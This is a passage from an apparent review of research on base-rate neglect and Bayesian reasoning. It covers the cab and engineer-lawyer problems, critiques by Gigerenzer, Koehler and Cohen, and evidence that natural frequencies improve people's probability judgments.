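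This explanation fails for a single draw. People who know that 70% of the chips are red presumably know that one random chip has a 70% chance of being red, so they aren't reasoning from a false belief. But their average b for a single draw is below 1.

### The strength of evidence and its weight

Griffin and Tversky proposed a theory in 1992 that covers both errors. They distinguish between the strength of evidence, or how extreme it is, and its weight, or how reliable it is. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where the strength is the letter's warmth and the weight is the writer's credibility. In a sample, the strength is the proportion and the weight is the number of cases. Griffin and Tversky think people form an impression from the strength and then adjust it too little for the weight. This would make them overconfident when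 the evidence is extreme but unreliable, and underconfident when it is moderate but reliable. Griffin and Tversky also count the base rate as weight, because it doesn't affect how well a description fits.

They tested the theory with samples of 3 to 33 draws. The proportion and the number of draws should each have had a coefficient of 1 in their analysis, but they reported 0.81 for the proportion and 0.31 for the number. Benjamin could not reproduce these figures from the published medians. He got 1.02 and 0.17, which also imply that people gave too little weight to the number of draws. Across many experiments, he estimates 0.85 and 0.41. If a person gives odds of 4 to 1 after one sample, a sample twice as large with the same proportions should raise them to 16 to 1. With a coefficient of 0.41, they would rise only to about 6 to 1.

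Griffin and Tversky found that participants were overconfident after 3 or 5 draws and underconfident after 9 or more. They suggested that this might explain why scientists in the 1969 survey trusted small samples too much while people in urn experiments trusted evidence too little. Benjamin is not convinced. The survey's samples had 15 to 100 cases, a range in which Griffin and Tversky's own participants were underconfident. Other experiments have also rarely found overconfidence with 3 or 5 draws. The survey questions were also of a different kind, since a scientist can be too sure that a result will repeat without being too sure which of two hypotheses is true.

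Another part of Griffin and Tversky's theory has more support. They argued that people focus on how well the evidence fits the leading hypothesis and pay too little attention to how well it fits the alternative. In one experiment, the leading hypothesis gave each draw a 60% chance of success. When the alternative put that chance at 50%, people who saw ten successes were 85% sure of the leading hypothesis, slightly above the correct 80%. When the alternative put it at only 25%, people who saw seven successes should have been 95% sure, but their median answer was 60%.

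### Weak and strong signals

If people pay too little attention to how reliable evidence is, they should underreact to reliable evidence and overreact to very unreliable evidence. Researchers had hardly looked for such overreaction. Benjamin's appendix lists over 500 groups of problems with simple two-way signals, and every signal was right at least 60% of the time. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) therefore gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths, including very weak ones. Each problem had two equally likely hypotheses and one signal, so a signal that is right 55% of the time should make a person 55% sure of the hypothesis it supports.

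People overreacted to signals that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to those that were right at least two-thirds of the time. Augenblick and colleagues measured a signal's strength as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and fitted a curve in which perceived strength is 0.88 times the true strength raised to the power 0.76.

| Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve | Implied b |
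|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

Griffin and Tversky's theory predicts this pattern, but Augenblick and colleagues explain it without appealing to resemblance. They think people have only a vague sense of how strong a signal is and shift their estimate towards a moderate value. In support, they found that people who read the signals less consistently made larger errors in both directions. In a separate test, people paid too little attention to the number of signals.

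The results qualify Benjamin's conclusion that people generally infer too little, because that conclusion came from experiments with fairly strong signals. Augenblick and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million prices for options on the American stock market. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it, and too little when the outcome was close. This evidence is less direct, because nobody knows how informative each piece of news was and prices also depend on how investors feel about risk.

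A vague sense of the signal's strength cannot explain base-rate neglect. The participants always started with even odds, so the experiment could not measure a, the weight people give the base rate. If we apply the fitted curve to the cab problem and give the base rate full weight, the answer is 35%, below the correct 41%, so people who say 80% must be making some other mistake.

### Causes and stories

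In 2007 the cognitive scientists Krynski and Tenenbaum proposed that people first build a picture of what causes what, then attach the numbers they have been given to it and work out the probabilities. They are likely to leave out any number that has no place in the picture. In the cab problem, a reader can easily see how a witness's eyesight affects what he reports, but the size of a fleet does not cause an accident. On this view, people should do better if they learn why a test gives false alarms (for example, a detector may mistake harmless scratches for cracks), even though the arithmetic stays the same. The representativeness account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

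Two experiments with 799 people in total used a version of the engineer-lawyer problem to test whether causes matter. Some participants imagined a society in which the government assigns jobs by personality, and others imagined one in which it assigns them at random. When the description and the base rate conflicted, people relied more on the base rate if they had imagined random assignment. But Bayes' rule requires this too, because a description of someone's personality is no evidence about his job if jobs have nothing to do with personality. The experiments therefore show that people notice when a description is uninformative, but they do not isolate causal thinking as the reason.

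A clearer test keeps the numbers fixed and changes only the story. Tversky and Kahneman did this in their accident version of the cab problem, and people's answers moved towards the correct one, as a causal account predicts. But answers moved even further in Bar-Hillel's intercom version, which gave the base rate no causal role.

Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, used 1988 data from 48 people to compare problems about urns with stories about cabs. Each person solved 12 problems, with the same sets of numbers used for urns and cabs. When there was one piece of evidence, the correct answer averaged 38%, while people's average answers were 38% to 44% for the urns and 60% to 77% for the cabs. Kopp suggests that urns keep people's attention on the starting probabilities, while the witness in the cab problems draws it to the evidence.

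This is a problem for any theory with fixed exponents, and also for representativeness. A blue ball resembles a mostly blue urn however common such urns are, so people who judged by resemblance should have neglected the base rate there too. The causal account does better, but only in part, because people's answers were also too high on the cab problems that gave base rates for accidents instead of fleet sizes. The good averages for the urns may overstate how well participants reasoned, since underweighting both the base rate and the evidence can also produce an answer near the correct one. The sample was small, and Kopp's attention explanation still needs a test that measures attention separately.

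### Adding, averaging and confusing probabilities

Some people may add the probabilities that Bayes' rule would multiply. Stengard and colleagues found that a linear-additive model, in which a person gives each number a fixed weight and adds up the results, best fitted participants who almost ignored the base rate. A Bayesian model best fitted those who took almost full account of it.

Adding and multiplying give different results when the base rate changes. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 9, as for the crack detector. If the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, the answer from Bayes' rule rises by 42 percentage points, but if the base rate rises from 50% to 59%, the answer rises by only 3 points. With a = 0.5, the increases are about 28 and 1.5 points. A person who adds would raise the answer by the same amount in both cases. Bar-Hillel's participants seem to have combined evidence this way when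 they averaged the two witnesses.

Some researchers propose that people may be making a simpler mistake, confusing the chance that the detector flags a cracked part with the chance that a flagged part is cracked. For the original detector, this mistake gives 90%, the same answer as ignoring the base rate. But the two mistakes give different answers if the false-positive rate changes. The table shows the chance an inspector would give that a flagged part is cracked, if 2% of parts are cracked and the detector flags 90% of the cracked ones.

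| How the inspector reasons | False-positive rate 10% | False-positive rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Bayes' rule | 15.5% | 6% |
| Gives the base rate half its weight (a = 0.5) | 56% | 30% |
| Ignores the base rate | 90% | 75% |
| Confuses the two probabilities | 90% | 90% |
| Averages the base rate and the sensitivity | 46% | 46% |

Researchers can therefore distinguish these accounts by giving each person many problems and changing one number at a time.

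Different causes may also operate at once. In four experiments published in 2023, 23 volunteers estimated the chance of cancer from a computer's reading of a mammogram, of drunkenness from a breathalyser, and of an enemy sniper from two kinds of drone evidence. The numbers in the problems accounted for only 30% to 45% of the variation in people's answers, and no single factor accounted for much more than half of that. The researchers concluded that neither base-rate neglect nor any other single cause could explain the errors. This is reasonable, but the experiments cannot establish which cause matters most, because a number that varies more has more opportunity to affect the answers. In the mammogram problems, for example, the base rate was always 0.5% or 5%, while the false-positive rate ranged from 5% to 95%.

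Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, varied the stereotypes and base rates much more evenly. They gave 151 people 240 quick choices each, such as whether a "muscular" person from a group of 50 bodybuilders and 950 accountants was a bodybuilder or an accountant. They used language models to measure how strongly each word suggested each group. About 54% of the participants relied mainly on the stereotype, 17% mainly on the base rate, and 28% on both.

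Beucler and colleagues explain all three groups with one process. A person gathers evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. How fast the evidence builds, and towards which answer, depends on a weighted sum of the stereotype and the base rate. This is similar to Bayes' rule because the researchers measured both kinds of information on a logarithmic scale, and adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The weights correspond to the exponents a and b, and they differ from person to person.

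If slow reasoning corrects fast intuition, as Kahneman and Frederick propose, more time should help. The model instead predicts that a person who gives the base rate almost no weight will use the extra time to gather more of the same one-sided evidence and reach the same wrong answer. Beucler and colleagues did not observe this, and they describe their modelling results as preliminary. Their participants had to respond quickly, so we do not know what the 54% would have said with more time. The 17% relied on base rates under the same time pressure, which is some evidence against the view that only slow reasoning takes account of them.

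## Are these answers really errors?

People who give a base rate little weight may have a good reason, such as doubting that it applies to the case. *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) therefore uses "base-rate neglect" only for the observation that people do not use a base rate, and "base-rate fallacy" for the further claim that they should have. Psychologists and philosophers have disputed that claim since the late 1970s.

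### Did participants believe the instructions?

In the engineer-lawyer problem, the proportions of the two professions matter only if someone picked the descriptions at random. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that this was so, but had written the descriptions themselves, most of them to fit a stereotype. A participant who suspected this would have been right to distrust the base rate.

People may reasonably doubt that base rates apply, because in everyday life the people whose jobs we guess are rarely a random sample. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of meeting a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party, where national employment figures are a poor starting point for guessing his profession. They also mention a German television programme on which experts guessed guests' jobs by asking yes-or-no questions. The programme selected its guests, so experts who started from the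 base rates would have done badly.

To remove the doubt, Gigerenzer and colleagues let people see the random selection for themselves. They tested 97 students at the University of Constance, using Kahneman and Tversky's descriptions of Jack and Dick and four descriptions of real engineers and lawyers by their close friends. About half of the students read the original instructions. The others saw ten sheets of paper, some marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer, in a ratio of 3 to 7 or 7 to 3. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one. The experimenter then unfolded it so that the student could read the description but not the letter on the back. Each student drew from six urns. (Unknown to them, all ten sheets in an urn carried the same description, so everyone judged the same six men.)

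The table gives the students' average estimate of the probability that a man was an engineer. The last column compares the effect of the base rate with the effect it should have had. To work this out, the researchers took each answer from the group with 70% engineers and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the same student should have said if 30% had been engineers.

| | 30% engineers | 70% engineers | Difference | Share of the correct difference |
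|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six men, students read that selection was random | 46.8% | 56.6% | 9.8 points | 35% |
| All six men, students drew the sheets | 43.9% | 61.2% | 17.3 points | 63% |
| Dick, students read that selection was random | 60.0% | 61.2% | 1.2 points | 4% |
| Dick, students drew the sheets | 55.6% | 73.4% | 17.8 points | 56% |

Gigerenzer (1991) argued more broadly that many supposed biases are not errors. He complained that social psychologists had begun attributing ethnocentric beliefs and many human conflicts to poor intuitive statistics. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that he had misrepresented their position and ignored important evidence. Their theory had never implied that people always ignore base rates, since their own participants used base rates when they had no description to read.

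The results of the random-drawing experiment favour Kahneman and Tversky's account. Drawing the sheets nearly doubled the effect of the base rate, but the effect was still less than two-thirds of what it should have been. Drawing may have helped by convincing the students that the selection was random, or by making them look at the proportions six times. Gigerenzer and colleagues expected drawing to direct attention to the base rates, and nobody asked the students whether they had believed the written instructions. Of the students who read the instructions, 26% reported judging by resemblance alone, compared with 14% of those who drew. But in both groups, about 41% said they considered the base rate only if the description left them undecided.

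Gigerenzer and colleagues also criticized the original study for using extremely stereotyped descriptions, for which even perfect reasoners would hardly change their answers with the base rate. If a description fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the correct probability that the person is an engineer is 93% with 30 engineers in the group and 99% with 70. If it fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the correct probabilities are 43% and 80%. The extreme descriptions may therefore have made base-rate neglect look worse than it was. But this cannot explain the answers about Dick, whose description Kahneman and Tversky wrote to give no clue to his profession.

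People used the base rates for Don, a student without a sketch, but not for the five boys from the same study whose sketches they read. Doubts about selection also fail to explain this difference, because if people had suspected the researchers of hand-picking the students, they should have discounted the base rates for Don as well.

In another experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues used a problem familiar from everyday life. They told 48 students how many of 34 games a German football team had won in a season, and the half-time score of one of those games, picked at random. The students then judged how likely it was that the team had won that game. Their median answers closely fitted Bayes' rule, with a one-goal lead doubling the odds of a win (a likelihood ratio of 2). Under that rule, a team that won 10 of its 34 games has a 45% chance of winning a game it leads by a goal at half-time,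 and a team that won 19 has a 72% chance. None of the 48 students ignored the base rate. The median answers of 144 other students, who each saw only one base rate, also showed no neglect.

The students did underestimate how much a lead matters. In the 306 games of the 1985–86 season, a one-goal lead at half-time had a likelihood ratio of about 3. Still, they gave the base rate its full weight, so people can do this without training. Tversky and Kahneman could reply that a team's record reflects how good it is, and they had already found that people use base rates that have a causal meaning.

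Distrust of the instructions can explain part of the neglect in the engineer-lawyer problem, but probably not most of it.

### Does Bayes' rule give only one answer?

In 1983 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out that the 41% answer to the cab problem depends on an assumption as well as the figures given. It assumes that the witness makes mistakes at the same rates on the street as in the court's test. The court would presumably have shown the witness equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, but 85% of the cabs in the city are Green.

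A witness who sees a cab at night has only a blurred impression of its colour and must decide how blue it has to look before he calls it Blue. If he knows that most cabs are Green, he will be right more often if he raises that standard. Signal detection theory, the usual model of such decisions, represents his impressions of Blue and Green cabs as two overlapping bell curves. In this model, suppose a witness is 80% accurate in the test and then sets the best standard for the city's mix of cabs. Out of 1,000 cabs, he will call about 64 of the 150 Blue ones (43%) and 26 of the 850 Green ones (3%) Blue, so he will be right about 71% of the time when he says "Blue".

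In a 2005 handbook chapter that reviews the dispute, the psychologist Craig McKenzie gives Birnbaum's figure for such a witness as 82%, almost exactly the answer most people give. The bell-curve calculation gives 71% instead, which is still far above 41%.

Birnbaum did not claim that participants think about the witness in this way, but the idea does fit one other result. In the version where Green cabs have 85% of the accidents but the two fleets are the same size, the witness has no reason to raise his standard, so the correct answer is 41% again. People did give lower answers to that version.

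The argument does not apply to laboratory tests, because a test's threshold for a positive result does not rise when a disease is rare. The argument therefore cannot excuse the Harvard doctors who answered 95%.

The 41% answer depends on other assumptions besides the witness's standard. The table shows how the correct answer varies with them. The witness's error rates match those in the test in every row except the second.

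| Assumption | Probability that the cab was Blue |
|---|---|
| 15% of the cabs that could have been involved are Blue | 41% |
| The same, but the witness raises his standard for saying "Blue" | 71% |
| 5% of the cabs in that district are Blue | 17% |
| 30% of the cabs that work at night are Blue | 63% |
| Half of the cabs that work at night are Blue | 80% |
| 15% of cabs are Blue, but each has twice as many accidents as a Green one | 59% |

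Most of these rows differ because each places the cab in a different population. The problem gives figures for cabs that operate in the city, but McKenzie points out that we could equally consider cabs that operate at night or throughout the state. He quotes the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who wrote in 1981 that there is "no generally accepted normative way of defining the appropriate population".

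A narrow population is usually more relevant, but its base rate is often less certain. If someone counted 20 cabs near the accident that night and found three Blue ones, the share would be 15%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, argues that knowing a base rate may permit but not require us to adopt it as our probability. He also allows that sometimes no single probability is justified. If we know only that between 10% and 50% of the cabs on a street at night are Blue, Bayes' rule gives a probability between 31% and 80% that the cab in the accident was Blue, and a reasonable person might decline to name one figure.

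The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (2012) went much further in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981. He argued that we accept a theory of good reasoning only if it agrees with our intuitions, so experiments cannot show that those intuitions are irrational. He concluded that apparent errors must come from participants who have not learned probability theory or from experimenters who are applying the wrong rule. Rules have been changed to fit intuition before. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians stopped advising gamblers simply to maximise their average winnings, because that advice implied paying any price for a game that almost nobody would pay much to play.

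Cohen's best-known example is a patient who has either disease A or disease B, where A is 19 times as common as B. Both are equally fatal without treatment, and combining the two treatments is dangerous. The patient tests positive for B, on a test that is right 80% of the time for either disease. By Bayes' rule he has only a 17% chance of having B, but Cohen thinks it would be irrational for him to take the treatment for A. His reason is that the patient cares about his own case, and the number of other people with each disease may have nothing to do with him.

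This argument is unconvincing once we count patients. Of 1,000 people with one of the diseases, 950 have A and 50 have B. The test will indicate B for 190 of those with A and 40 of those with B. Treating all 230 for A would give 190 of them the right treatment, while treating them all for B would give it to only 40. Each patient cares about his own survival, and the treatment for A gives him a better chance. Cohen would be right about a patient who had reason to think that B accounted for more than 20% of cases among people like him, because the treatment for B would then be the better choice.

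The chance that a cab the witness calls Blue is Blue depends on the proportion of cabs that are Blue. Some philosophers defend the answer of 80% by comparing the witness with a marksman, whose chance of hitting the target doesn't depend on how well the rest of his regiment shoots, but this comparison applies only to the witness's chance of recognising a Blue cab.

McKenzie reports that most psychologists rejected Cohen's general argument. People's intuitions also conflict with each other, so they cannot all be right. For example, people agreed that Dick's description was worthless, yet it changed their answers.

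Gigerenzer also objected, because some statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency. On that definition, one particular cab has no probability of being Blue, so no answer about that cab can violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people also make large and systematic errors when they judge frequencies. The hospital problem, which asks about the number of days in a year, is an example.

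The objection about assumptions shows that a single answer to the cab problem is not wrong simply because it differs from 41%. It does not justify giving the same answer whatever the base rate, because every figure in the table would change if the share of Blue cabs changed.

### Are stated base rates artificial?

Koehler's 1996 review warned against applying Bayes' rule mechanically and questioned whether the laboratory results apply to real decisions. He concluded that researchers had overstated the base-rate fallacy. He argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that how much depends on the task. People making real decisions may also have aims other than estimating a probability accurately.

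A juror, for example, may have aims other than estimating a probability. She may think it unfair to hold a company responsible for an accident just because it owns most of the cabs in the city. That is a reasonable view about what courts should count as evidence, but it does not change the probability that the cab was Green.

The design of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments helps explain Koehler's doubts about the laboratory. As McKenzie explains, they needed problems in which resemblance and probability theory give different answers to test whether people judge by resemblance. This is a sensible way to identify a mental process, but it cannot show how often people go wrong in daily life. Kahneman and Tversky compared their method with the study of optical illusions, which reveal how normal vision works. In 1982 they conceded that "the method has become a significant part of the message".

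*Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), one of many commentaries published with Koehler's review, argues that the fallacy depends on experiments in which each piece of information is clearly either a base rate or evidence about the individual, and people consider the two kinds in separate stages. Real situations may not divide this way, and the fallacy would then have no clear definition. Suppose a doctor sees a 60-year-old smoker with a cough during a flu outbreak. The patient's age and smoking are facts about him, but they also place him in a population with its own rates of disease. The doctor may also learn about the outbreak after examining him.

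Bayes' rule does not depend on these labels, or on the order in which the doctor learns the facts. If she is consistent, she gets the same result whether she starts with the rate of lung cancer among all adults and treats smoking as evidence, or starts with the rate among smokers. The commentary does show that an observer may be unable to say which fact the doctor neglected. In some real situations the division is clear, as when a hospital screens thousands of people without symptoms for one disease. Other commentators on Koehler's review insisted that base rates matter in medicine and in predicting violent crime.

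Experienced professionals do seem to use base rates they have learned on the job. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) reports two of Koehler's examples. Auditors learned how often errors occur in financial statements most easily by encountering them firsthand. Doctors who had learned from experience that few of their patients had pneumonia relied heavily on that base rate when making diagnoses.

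Koehler was therefore right that researchers cannot assume professionals will make the same mistakes in familiar work. But some professionals have to interpret a stated figure about a condition they have rarely seen, and we can learn little from his examples about how well they will do it.

### Does the method produce the errors?

Lejarraga and Hertwig think the difference between learning from experience and reading a description explains a sudden change in psychologists' view of human reasoning. In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory was a suitable basis for models of how people judge. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman rejected this conclusion in the article that introduced Steve the librarian. By August 2020, other publications had cited the 1974 article 15,159 times and the 1967 review 497 times.

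The older experiments usually let people learn. In a 1965 study, Edwards and his colleagues drew 12 poker chips one at a time from one of two bags, and participants revised their estimates after each chip. The participants then found out which bag the chips had come from and started again. Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 version described the whole sample in writing and asked for one answer.

To find out whether this difference was typical, Lejarraga and Hertwig classified 163 experiments from the 1967 review and all 30 from four articles that Kahneman and Tversky published between 1971 and 1973.

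| | Experiments in the 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Asked about people rather than objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

Payment was about equally common in both groups of experiments, and differences in the participants did not seem to explain the opposite conclusions. Written descriptions then became standard. In 70 articles on Bayesian reasoning published after 1974, experiments rarely included practice or feedback, and the median number of answers was 7. In all, Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments, including some on other kinds of judgment.

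These counts show that the method and the conclusions changed together, but not that one caused the other. The original results are hard to compare because Edwards plotted hundreds of answers from each of a few people, while Kahneman and Tversky reported one median for each group. Better evidence comes from experiments that present the same problem both as a description and through experience. In 2017 Armstrong and Spaniol tested 80 younger and 80 older adults on screening for two imaginary diseases. Some read the statistics, and others watched a slideshow of representative patients. The errors of those who read the statistics were about five times as large as the errors of those who watched the slideshow. In 2021 Schulze and Hertwig found that adults gave the correct probability 18% of the time from descriptions and 79% from experience.

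This is a large improvement, but the two forms test different abilities. Someone who reads about the crack detector must combine the base rate with two error rates. Someone who watches an inspector open 116 flagged parts and find 18 cracks can get the right answer without using Bayes' rule, just by remembering that about one in six was cracked.

Experience does not always lead to good decisions. In one study, participants looked at photographs of people and guessed whether each person pictured was for or against seat belts. Participants who learned from feedback that 80% were in favour guessed "for" about 80% of the time, while those without feedback did so about half the time. If the photographs gave no clue, guessing "for" 80% of the time would be right in 68% of cases, while always guessing "for" would be right in 80%.

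The slideshows also gave people a representative set of cases, which everyday experience may not provide. A doctor who sees 20 patients has a 98% chance of seeing nobody with a disease that affects 1 in 1,000. Lejarraga and Hertwig acknowledge that small or unrepresentative samples and unclear feedback can mislead people. Experience may also do less to correct errors about sample size. The people who learned in a computer game to wait for more dots did no better afterwards on written questions about samples.

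Lejarraga and Hertwig mention another possible reason for the conflict between the two traditions. People's answers contain random errors, which tend to pull averages towards the middle of the scale. When the right answer is 97%, the average will be too low and people will look conservative. When the right answer is 2%, the average will be too high and they will seem to neglect the base rate. This may explain some of the results, but random errors would not lead so many people to answer exactly 80% in the cab problem.

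The method clearly affects how well people do, so results from written problems alone do not show how well people reason in general. But people also read probabilities outside the laboratory, for example in weather forecasts and medicine leaflets. Lejarraga and Hertwig accept that both kinds of experiment represent part of ordinary life. A reader who draws the wrong conclusion from a written figure has still made an error, even if they would have learned the right one from a few hundred cases.

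### Which answers are wrong on any reasonable assumptions?

One way to decide is to work out what would have to be true for a common answer to be right.

| Common answer | What would make it right |
|---|---|
| Two hospitals with 15 and 45 births a day have about the same number of days with over 60% boys | Boys make up about 58% of all births |
| Ten more subjects have an 85% chance of giving a significant result | The true effect is about 1.7 times the observed one |
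| A positive test for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 means a 95% chance of having it | About half of the people tested have the disease |
| The cab has an 80% chance of being Blue | Half of the cabs that could have been involved are Blue |
| Tom W. is more likely to study computer science than humanities and education | The sketch fits computer science students more than 2.9 times as often |

The answer about the hospitals and the scientists' answer of 85% are both wrong on any reasonable assumptions. The objections about base rates don't apply to these two problems, because neither requires people to decide whether a base rate is relevant.

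The doctors' answer of 95% is also wrong. The question ruled out any knowledge of symptoms, so they couldn't assume, as they reasonably might with real patients, that the person was tested because something seemed to be the matter. Even if 1 in 20 of the people tested had the disease, a positive result would mean only about a 51% chance of having it.

A single answer of 80% to the cab problem could be right under assumptions that a sensible person might make, and so could the ranking for Tom W. The evidence of error comes from comparisons, such as the finding that people's answers hardly change when the base rate does.

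Gigerenzer and colleagues' own experiment provides one of the best comparisons, because the students drew the sheets themselves. With 70% engineers, they gave Dick an average 73% chance of being one. This is reasonable if his description fits engineers slightly better than lawyers, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. With 30% engineers, the same ratio gives about 34%, but the other group's average was 56%. These averages do not show that every student made a mistake, but no single likelihood ratio can make both of them correct.

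## What helps people reason better?

Psychologists have improved people's answers to base-rate problems mostly by rewriting the problems. Their usual test case, adapted from a 1982 study by David Eddy, is to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is positive. In the problem, 1% of women who attend routine screening at age 40 have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 doctors put the chance between 70% and 80%.

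### The same problem in counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that much of the difficulty of base-rate problems comes from stating them in percentages. They rewrote the problems in natural frequencies, which are counts that keep the base rate visible. In one example, 10 out of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of these 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

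| Step | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the share without cancer | 100% − 1% = 99% | – |
| Find the share with cancer and a positive result | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | – |
| Find the share without cancer but with a positive result | 99% × 9.6% = 9.5% | – |
| Add up the positive results | 0.8% + 9.5% = 10.3% | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Divide | 0.8 ÷ 10.3 = 7.8% | 8 ÷ 103 = 7.8% |

The reader doesn't need to do the subtraction or either multiplication, because whoever wrote the counts has already done them. Nor does the reader need to consider the base rate separately, because the counts of 8 and 95 already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people and remembers that 8 of those with a certain symptom had a disease and 95 did not. She can judge the next patient with that symptom correctly even if she has forgotten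 how common the disease is.

Counts work this way only if they come from one population in its natural proportions. Suppose researchers test 1,000 women with cancer and 1,000 without. In the first group 800 will test positive, and in the second 96 will, so a woman with a positive result seems to have an 89% chance of having cancer. That figure is too high because the equal groups replace a base rate of 1% with one of 50%.

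*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) reports that the share of correct answers among Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants, who received no training, rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies. It also reports a smaller gain, from 20% to 39%, among 440 business students and executives who worked on problems about topics such as faulty supplies and tax audits.

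Doctors also reason better when statistics are presented as counts instead of percentages. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, describe an experiment on a screening test for colon cancer. Only 0.3% of the people screened have the disease. The test detects half of these cases but also wrongly flags 3% of everyone else, so a patient with a positive result has about a 5% chance of having cancer. Of the 24 doctors who read percentages, only 1 came close to this figure, and their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Of another 24 who read counts, 16 found the right answer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported a lower success rate across four diagnostic problems, with 46% of doctors answering correctly when they had counts.

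A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the results of many studies. On average, 4% of people solved base-rate problems when the information was given as probabilities, and 24% did when it was given as natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore help about 20 more people in every 100 get the right answer, but 76 still fail.

### Why three quarters still fail

In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) suspected that many people who are given counts do not use them. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem in percentages and another in counts, and required them to write down their calculations. The researchers worded the question about counts so that either "5%" or "10 out of 200" would be a natural reply, to leave the choice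 of method open.

When the problem used counts, 49% of the students converted them into probabilities before calculating. When it used percentages, only 18% converted them into counts. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Format of the problem | Student calculated with probabilities | Student calculated with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 13% | 53% |
| Counts | 9% | 61% |

The method the students used therefore mattered much more than the format of the problem. Weber and colleagues suggest that years of school exercises had taught the students to calculate with probabilities, and that some may have thought counts were not proper mathematics. They compare this to a 1942 experiment by Abraham Luchins, who taught people a complicated way to measure out water with three jars. Most kept using it when a much simpler method would work, and many failed a problem that only the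 simpler method could solve.

The students chose their own method, so those who used counts may have already understood the problem better. However, the stronger mathematics students, who gave more than twice as many correct answers as the others, were no more likely to use counts. Even if every student had used counts and succeeded as often as those who did, 39% of the answers would still have been wrong. People with less mathematical training may switch away from counts less often, in which case switching would explain less of their failure.

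People also often struggle to choose the right group to divide by. The problem describes 8 of the 10 women with cancer, but the question is about the 103 women with a positive result, a number the text doesn't give. In experiments by Talboy and Schneider, reviewed in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), nearly everyone who failed had used numbers straight from the problem, such as the total number of people.

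### Are minds suited to counts, or do counts show how groups fit together?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that counts help because of how minds evolved. Humans and other animals learned about their surroundings by encountering cases one at a time, long before percentages existed, so their minds should work best with counts. They compare a person who fails with percentages to a pocket calculator that can multiply but fails when someone enters binary numbers. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that people have evolved mechanisms for reasoning about frequencies.

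In 2007, Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman argued instead that counts help because they make nested sets visible, so readers can see that the 8 women are part of the 10, and the 10 are part of the 1,000. In their view, seeing this prompts people to reason about the groups instead of giving the first answer that comes to mind. If they are right, any wording or picture that shows how the groups fit together should help, even if it contains no counts of people or events.

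Both sides accept that natural frequencies simplify the arithmetic, so the finding that people do better with them cannot settle the dispute. To settle it, researchers have to show the groups clearly without using frequencies. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tried this in 2001 by asking about one person's "chances". In one problem, Mary is about to take a test, and participants say how many chances out of 10 she has of showing a symptom, and how many of those are also chances of having the disease. Participants did well even though the questions were about a single person.

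Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, reply that "3 chances out of 10" is effectively a frequency. In an earlier experiment, Brase gave people problems with this wording and then asked how they had thought about the numbers. Those who had taken the chances as frequencies did better than those who had taken them as probabilities, although everyone read the same text and needed the same arithmetic. This supports the frequency account but is not decisive, because Brase asked the question after people had worked on the problems, and those who had found the solution may have been more likely to describe it in counts.

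Researchers have also tested the two accounts with pictures. Brase found that arrays of small icons, which people can count, helped more than overlapping circles, which show how groups are related. Circles with dots inside gave results in between. But when Miroslav Sirota and his colleagues varied how realistic the icons were and kept the type of diagram the same, it made no difference. Their diagrams helped only when they clarified relations between groups that the text had left obscure. An array of icons both shows the groups and lets people count their members, so either account could explain why it helps.

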